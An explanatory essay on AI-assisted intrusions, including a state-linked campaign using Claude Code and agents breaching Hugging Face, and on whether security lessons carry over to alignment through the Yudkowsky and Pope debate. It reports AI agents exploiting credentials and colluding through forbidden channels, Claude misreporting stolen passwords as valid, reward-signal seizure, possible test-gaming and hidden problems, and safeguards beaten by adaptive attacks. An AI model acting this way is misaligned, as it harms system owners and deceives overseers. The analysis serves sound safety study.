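In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude looked for vulnerabilities in the targets' systems, wrote exploit code and collected passwords. It also sometimes presented passwords that did not work as valid, or public information as secret.

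Anthropic's claim that the attackers used AI is credible because it could see their requests to its service. But it did not name the targets or publish technical traces that other companies could check. Its account also does not establish that Claude found any zero-days in widely used software, since a previously unknown flaw in one company's own website may affect only that company.

*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes one person who used two AI systems to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The security company Gambit Security reconstructed the campaign from materials it had recovered from the attacker. In May 2026, another security company, Sysdig, recorded an attack on Marimo, a tool for running Python code. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the attacker got in through a known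 flaw, and an AI agent then appears to have used stolen credentials to reach a database and copy its contents, all in under an hour. Sysdig inferred the agent's role from the attacker's behaviour.

These cases support the claim that attackers use AI to run intrusions, but the evidence that they use it to find zero-days is weaker. For example, Google did not say how attackers had found the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep later identified.

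An exploit usually looks the same whether a person or a model found the flaw. Even Hugging Face, which had logs of thousands of actions, could not identify the model from them. An AI company can report misuse of its own service, but it cannot see what attackers do with a model they run on their own computers. There are therefore probably more cases than have been confirmed, though nobody knows how many more.

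Overall trends do not settle the question either. Google counted 90 zero-days used in attacks in 2025, fewer than in 2023. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023. Most of that fall came before language models could do much of this work, so a short delay is not in itself evidence that attackers used AI. Lbath and colleagues saw no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack in 2026.

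If attackers were using automated discovery on a large scale, zero-day attacks should eventually become more common, especially against software that few people had searched for vulnerabilities before. Small organisations that use such software are the least likely to investigate how someone broke in, so the increase could take a long time to appear in the statistics.

### Whether attackers need new flaws

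Most intrusions do not require a new flaw. In Verizon's 2025 figures, 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, new or old. If easier discovery doubled the number of those breaches and changed nothing else, the total would rise by only 20%.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes a similar point about Hugging Face. Once the agents could run code there, they relied mainly on exposed credentials, and only their speed and autonomy were new. The recommended defences are also old: giving each account only the access it needs, replacing credentials often and monitoring their use. Fixing every bug in Hugging Face's software would not have corrected the account with excessive rights.

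Hugging Face agrees that the weaknesses were ordinary but draws a different lesson. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quoted by Willison (2026), the company writes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Agents can try more routes than a person can and replace a failed one faster. In a company with thousands of accounts, a human intruder might never check the one with the wrong permissions, but hundreds of agents can check them all. Automated search therefore threatens badly configured networks for the same reason it threatens badly tested code.

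Cheaper search also changes which targets are worth attacking. At $100 an hour, the 20 hours that AISI estimates for The Last Ones would cost $2,000. An attacker who expects to earn $10,000 from each company they break into would need to succeed in one try out of five to break even. At $168 a try, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the better-protected network, they would need to succeed in only about one out of 60. These figures exclude the cost of first getting into the network and of avoiding its defenders, so the real gap may be smaller.

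The Verizon figures reflect what attackers chose when exploits were expensive. At the prices assumed earlier, an attacker would choose a $50 password over a $500 exploit. If the company switches to passkeys, which leave no password to steal, the exploit may become the cheaper way in. If better models cut the price of an exploit to $20, attackers may prefer it even where passwords still work. The share of breaches that begin with an exploit could then rise well above 20%, although some of those breaches would have happened anyway, with a password.

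The sceptics are right that code flaws are only part of the problem, and an organisation with leaked administrator passwords should deal with those first. But this is not a strong reason to expect little change, because the agents at Hugging Face found the leaked credentials and bad permissions as well as the code flaws. Defenders can use the same kind of search, and OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously run their own agents against their networks to catch such mistakes as they appear. A company can often correct an account with excessive rights the same day, without waiting for a volunteer to write a patch.

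## What the record implies for aligning AI systems

Alignment means making AI systems act as their developers intend. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and stay within its permissions, then test whether it does. Some researchers argue that these safeguards, like software before automated search, may hold only because nobody has yet searched hard enough for their failures.

### The argument from security

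In *The Security Mindset* (Schneier on Security, 2008), Bruce Schneier recalls opening an ant farm that contained a card to send in for the ants. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote on the card. He uses the term "security mindset" for this habit of asking how a system could fail.

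Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea to AI in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue. In one example, a program accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs, and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ causes trouble, so a computer that tries a billion random inputs per second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one on purpose.

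Yudkowsky thinks a searcher's hostility matters less than how strongly it optimizes, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. The FFmpeg and OpenBSD flaws fit this account, since ordinary videos had apparently not exposed the FFmpeg flaw in 16 years, nor had ordinary network traffic exposed the OpenBSD flaw in 27.

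An AI system can be such a process even if it has no wish to harm anyone. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that does whatever earns the most reward. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would teach AIXI to do what they wanted by controlling its reward. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could earn more by seizing control of the reward signal. AIXI would then be doing what its design specifies.

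According to the same article, a design's survival of every attack so far is only probabilistic evidence that it will survive the next one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attackers were to expose a flaw. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If testers would expose a flaw 5% of the time, a clean test raises the probability that the safeguard is sound from 50% to 51%. If they would expose it 90% of the time, a clean test raises the probability to 91%.

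Yudkowsky recommends relying on fewer assumptions. A programmer worried about stolen passwords might encrypt the password file with seven keys and hide them in different places. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But a flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk would expose every key. If the chance of such a flaw is 1%, the attacker's chance is at least 1% however many keys there are. A better design stores only a hash of each password, so the program can check a password without being able to recover it.

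For AI, he recommends designs that stay safe even if the developers misjudge how fast a system improves. For example, the system could stop after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve more, so that safety doesn't depend on someone pressing a button in time. He also thinks developers should never build a system that searches for harmful plans and then count on the search to find nothing.

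*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares safety training with reactive security, in which defenders counter each attack after someone finds it. A 2026 Quillette essay compares Claude Mythos Preview to AlphaGo, the Go program whose "Move 37" surprised experts in 2016. The essay argues that the model's discoveries show how few of the possible attacks people had explored.

### Pope's objections

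Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, objected to comparing AI alignment to computer security in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). His main reason was that training a model to have good values usually involves no intelligent opponent.

Pope argues that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon becomes almost useless, because attackers switch to the remaining 1%. But a training technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time remains that reliable, in Pope's view, because the training process does not adapt to defeat it.

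It matters whether a success rate counts training runs or requests. No attacker chooses the bad run when 99 of 100 training runs produce a good model, but a user can search for the 1% of requests on which a finished model behaves badly. Pope accepts that users attack deployed models this way, but he argues that good values don't require perfect resistance. Torture or starvation could make almost any person act badly, yet people with good values try to avoid such situations. He thinks an AI could similarly try to avoid inputs that would corrupt it.

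Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares support their prediction of catastrophe with parables and analogies rather than evidence. The software cases partly answer this objection, since they are real tests of defences against stronger searchers. But applying results about software to a model's values still requires an analogy.

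### Where the opponent could come from

In the comments on Pope's post, one reader objected that the purpose of AI is to build something intelligent, so the opponent could come from inside the system. A safeguard might work only because the model cannot yet think about how to get around it. Pope replied that the laws governing training do not "think back" at developers, but he agreed that a misaligned AI would, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate.

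The reader accepted that training is neutral but pointed out that it searches for a model that scores well. If many models with bad aims would score equally well, developers need to choose the training goal and data as suspiciously as a security expert would, before any opponent exists. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often ordinary training produces bad aims, which cannot be determined from counts of software bugs.

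The attack on Hugging Face is more relevant because AI agents carried it out with no human attacker directing them. The agents searched on their own for ways around the limits of a test, whereas Pope wrote in 2023 that adversarial pressure came from ChatGPT's users, not from ChatGPT. The attack does not refute his claim about training, because OpenAI had assigned the agents to exploit software with some safeguards turned off.

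The newsletter post *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* suggests that training may encourage models to search for flaws. When developers reward a model for solving programming tasks, they can also reward it for breaking assumptions built into those tasks, which is much like finding a vulnerability. This is conjecture about how Mythos Preview acquired its skills, but a model could come to search for flaws in this way without a hostile person or training process.

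A better-aligned model can still be more dangerous if it is also more capable, because its failures can do more harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. If failures become half as common but ten times as harmful, the expected harm is five times as large.

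### Confirming that something is wrong

A sanitizer can confirm a memory error automatically, and anyone with the input that triggered the error can usually reproduce it. No comparable test exists for a model's aims. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in 10,000 tests, the results would be the same whether it had learned to avoid harm or only to refuse requests that look like tests.

If the tests are a random sample of ordinary requests, 10,000 clean results suggest a failure rate below about 0.03%. That limit does not apply to requests someone has deliberately chosen to be unlike the tests. It also gives little evidence of why the model behaves as it does.

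Pope criticizes Yudkowsky by pointing to the lack of a clear test. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to recognize human happiness and rewarding them when people were happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Pope doubts Hibbard's plan would work but does not think this objection disproves it, because the objection works only if a trained agent simply tries to maximize its reward.

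Experiments have not always settled disagreements. Some researchers worried that training could produce self-reinforcing patterns that take over the search and use it for their own purposes. One person built an artificial example in which this happened. When someone else increased the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000, still far fewer than in a real model, the results were very different and weakly suggested that such patterns become rarer as dimensions increase. People continued to disagree about what either experiment meant for real systems.

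If researchers cannot agree on what counts as a failure of values, they cannot confidently claim that a model has failed, or treat a lack of agreed failures as proof that it has succeeded. Specific actions are easier to judge. A tester can plant a fake password and check whether the model reveals it, so searching for this kind of failure is much more like searching for software bugs.

### Repairing a learned behaviour

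The photo viewer's flaw was on one line, and limiting the copy to 64 bytes fixed it for captions of every length. A language model's tendency to help with attacks depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers adjust through training, so no single line contains it.

Developers often respond to a successful attack by training the model on more examples. Pope notes that ChatGPT became much harder to trick after OpenAI trained it against the methods people had used. But *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* points out that blocking known methods, such as asking in another language or encoding the request, does not guarantee that no others will work.

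Pope gives task vectors as an example of a more direct edit. Researchers train a model on a task and record how each weight changes, and these changes form the task vector. If training moves three weights from (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) to (0.53, −0.24, 0.10), the task vector is (0.03, −0.04, 0). Adding it to the original model's weights improves performance on the task, and subtracting it reduces performance. Models also keep working after other changes that would ruin most programs, such as swapping nearby layers.

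Developers can change learned behaviour without locating it in one place, but they cannot tell from this whether the behaviour is gone. A model that has become worse at planning attacks on average might still plan one when a request is worded differently. Software patches can be incomplete too, but reviewers can read a patch and see what is wrong, which nobody can yet do with a change to billions of weights.

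### From decades of survival to safety

Software can go years without a reported vulnerability because the searches were weak. According to Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), AI models from five years earlier could not have found the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found. Withstanding a strong search can be real evidence of security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD found nothing worse than a crash, which is better evidence of its quality than several more years without a reported vulnerability would have been.

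Accepting imperfect defences can still be sensible. One commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel to the dialogue, had seen large companies tolerate weak protection against fraud. The losses were a tiny part of the companies' costs, so stronger protection might not have been worth the money. This reasoning would fail if fraudsters suddenly became more numerous or more powerful, and automated search has brought that kind of change to software.

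AI models have much shorter records, and a new model's weights can all differ from its predecessor's. In the sequel, Yudkowsky treats novelty as a serious problem in itself, because developers of a very new kind of system have to invent best practices instead of looking them up.

The software record cannot show that today's models have dangerous aims that a stronger searcher would expose. Researchers had estimates of how many bugs typical code contains before Mythos Preview searched anything, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how often training produces harmful aims. In *Security Mindset*, the security practitioner elspood argues that a system will have any failure its designers did not deliberately prevent. That is a useful warning to programmers, but it assumes something Pope disputes, that training on human examples does not tend to produce acceptable values unless designers separately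 protect against every possible failure.

### From a defender's head start to a lasting advantage

Anthropic expects that models like Mythos Preview may benefit attackers at first but will benefit defenders in the long run, because defenders can fix bugs before releasing new code. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) also predicts that defenders will eventually have the advantage, as AI learns to write more secure software.

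*Cybersecurity after Mythos* bases a similar argument on OpenBSD. If old bugs were practically unlimited, Mythos Preview should have found a thousand there instead of one. Finding so few suggests each additional bug is harder to find, so a defender who searches first leaves fewer for attackers to find. The post proposes testing this by seeing how well later models find bugs in code that AI has already helped secure.

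In an early result, Mozilla's April search of Firefox left many old bugs for later searches to find, so a head start removes only the bugs the defender finds and fixes. Drew Breunig, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), describes security as a spending race in which defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers spend on using them. In the Garfinkel–Dafoe model, fixes must also reach users in time.

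Developers have a similar head start over people who try to misuse a model, because they can attack it themselves before release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also update it for every user at once, which PHP's maintainers could not do. It loses this advantage if it publishes the weights, since it cannot make other people replace their copies.

The comparison with software security is less useful if the model itself may be the opponent. A fuzzer has no aims that could lead it to hide a crash, but a capable model with bad aims might hide a problem it found in another model. Developers would need to know that the checking model is trustworthy, which is the same problem they were trying to solve.

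Pope suggests training several models and having them check one another, or searching for inputs on which they behave differently. If each of three models had an independent 1% chance of having bad values, the chance that all three did would be one in a million. But a mistake in their shared training data could give all three the same fault, and they might then agree on every test. Yudkowsky's seven keys have the same problem, because one flaw can defeat every layer at once.

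Arbital also raises the possibility that AI systems meant to oppose each other would find a way to cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information through channels they were not supposed to have. But they were all working on similar tests, so their cooperation is weak evidence about what models with opposing tasks would do.

### From barriers in software to learned behaviour

A barrier around a model is ordinary software, so developers can apply the lessons of software security directly. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a proven boundary with a model's learned resistance to malicious instructions. Consistent with the proof, no attacker in its tests could authorize a forbidden action, even with the most information about the defence. The model's resistance had no such guarantee, and although it stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks, it could stop fewer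 when attackers adapt.

Even a proof covers only the properties it describes. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that performs a dangerous action only after receiving a password. Its builder proves that it never accepts a wrong password and that its only replies are "Yep" and "Nope". But the program compares passwords one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject.

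The proof was correct but did not cover timing, so an attacker can use these delays to work out the password letter by letter. A password of 20 lowercase letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, but guessing each letter separately takes at most 26 × 20 = 520 guesses, plus repeats to measure the small delays reliably. A fuzzer uses the same kind of feedback to get past a check that examines one byte at a time.

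A model's learned refusal slows attackers more than it prevents them from succeeding, because a user can keep rewording a forbidden request until one version works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which adjust to the safeguard they target, got past most of the language model safeguards tested.

Training could still produce a more reliable protection despite these failures, but the methods behind software's hard barriers can't be applied directly to build one. The proof for seL4 starts from an exact specification of what the kernel should do, and nobody has a comparable specification of an AI that doesn't want to cause harm.

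Arbital nevertheless argues that good aims should be the first line of defence. People might be unable to contain a system much more intelligent than themselves, because it could find a way around the barrier that they had not considered. A secure environment is still useful in case the attempt to give the AI good aims fails.

Anthropic takes a similar position on the cybersecurity incidents involving its own models in 2026. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, but it also wants Claude to behave appropriately when isolation fails. Engineers can inspect and block the network connections, but they have to judge how Claude would behave without that protection from tests of situations they have thought to try.
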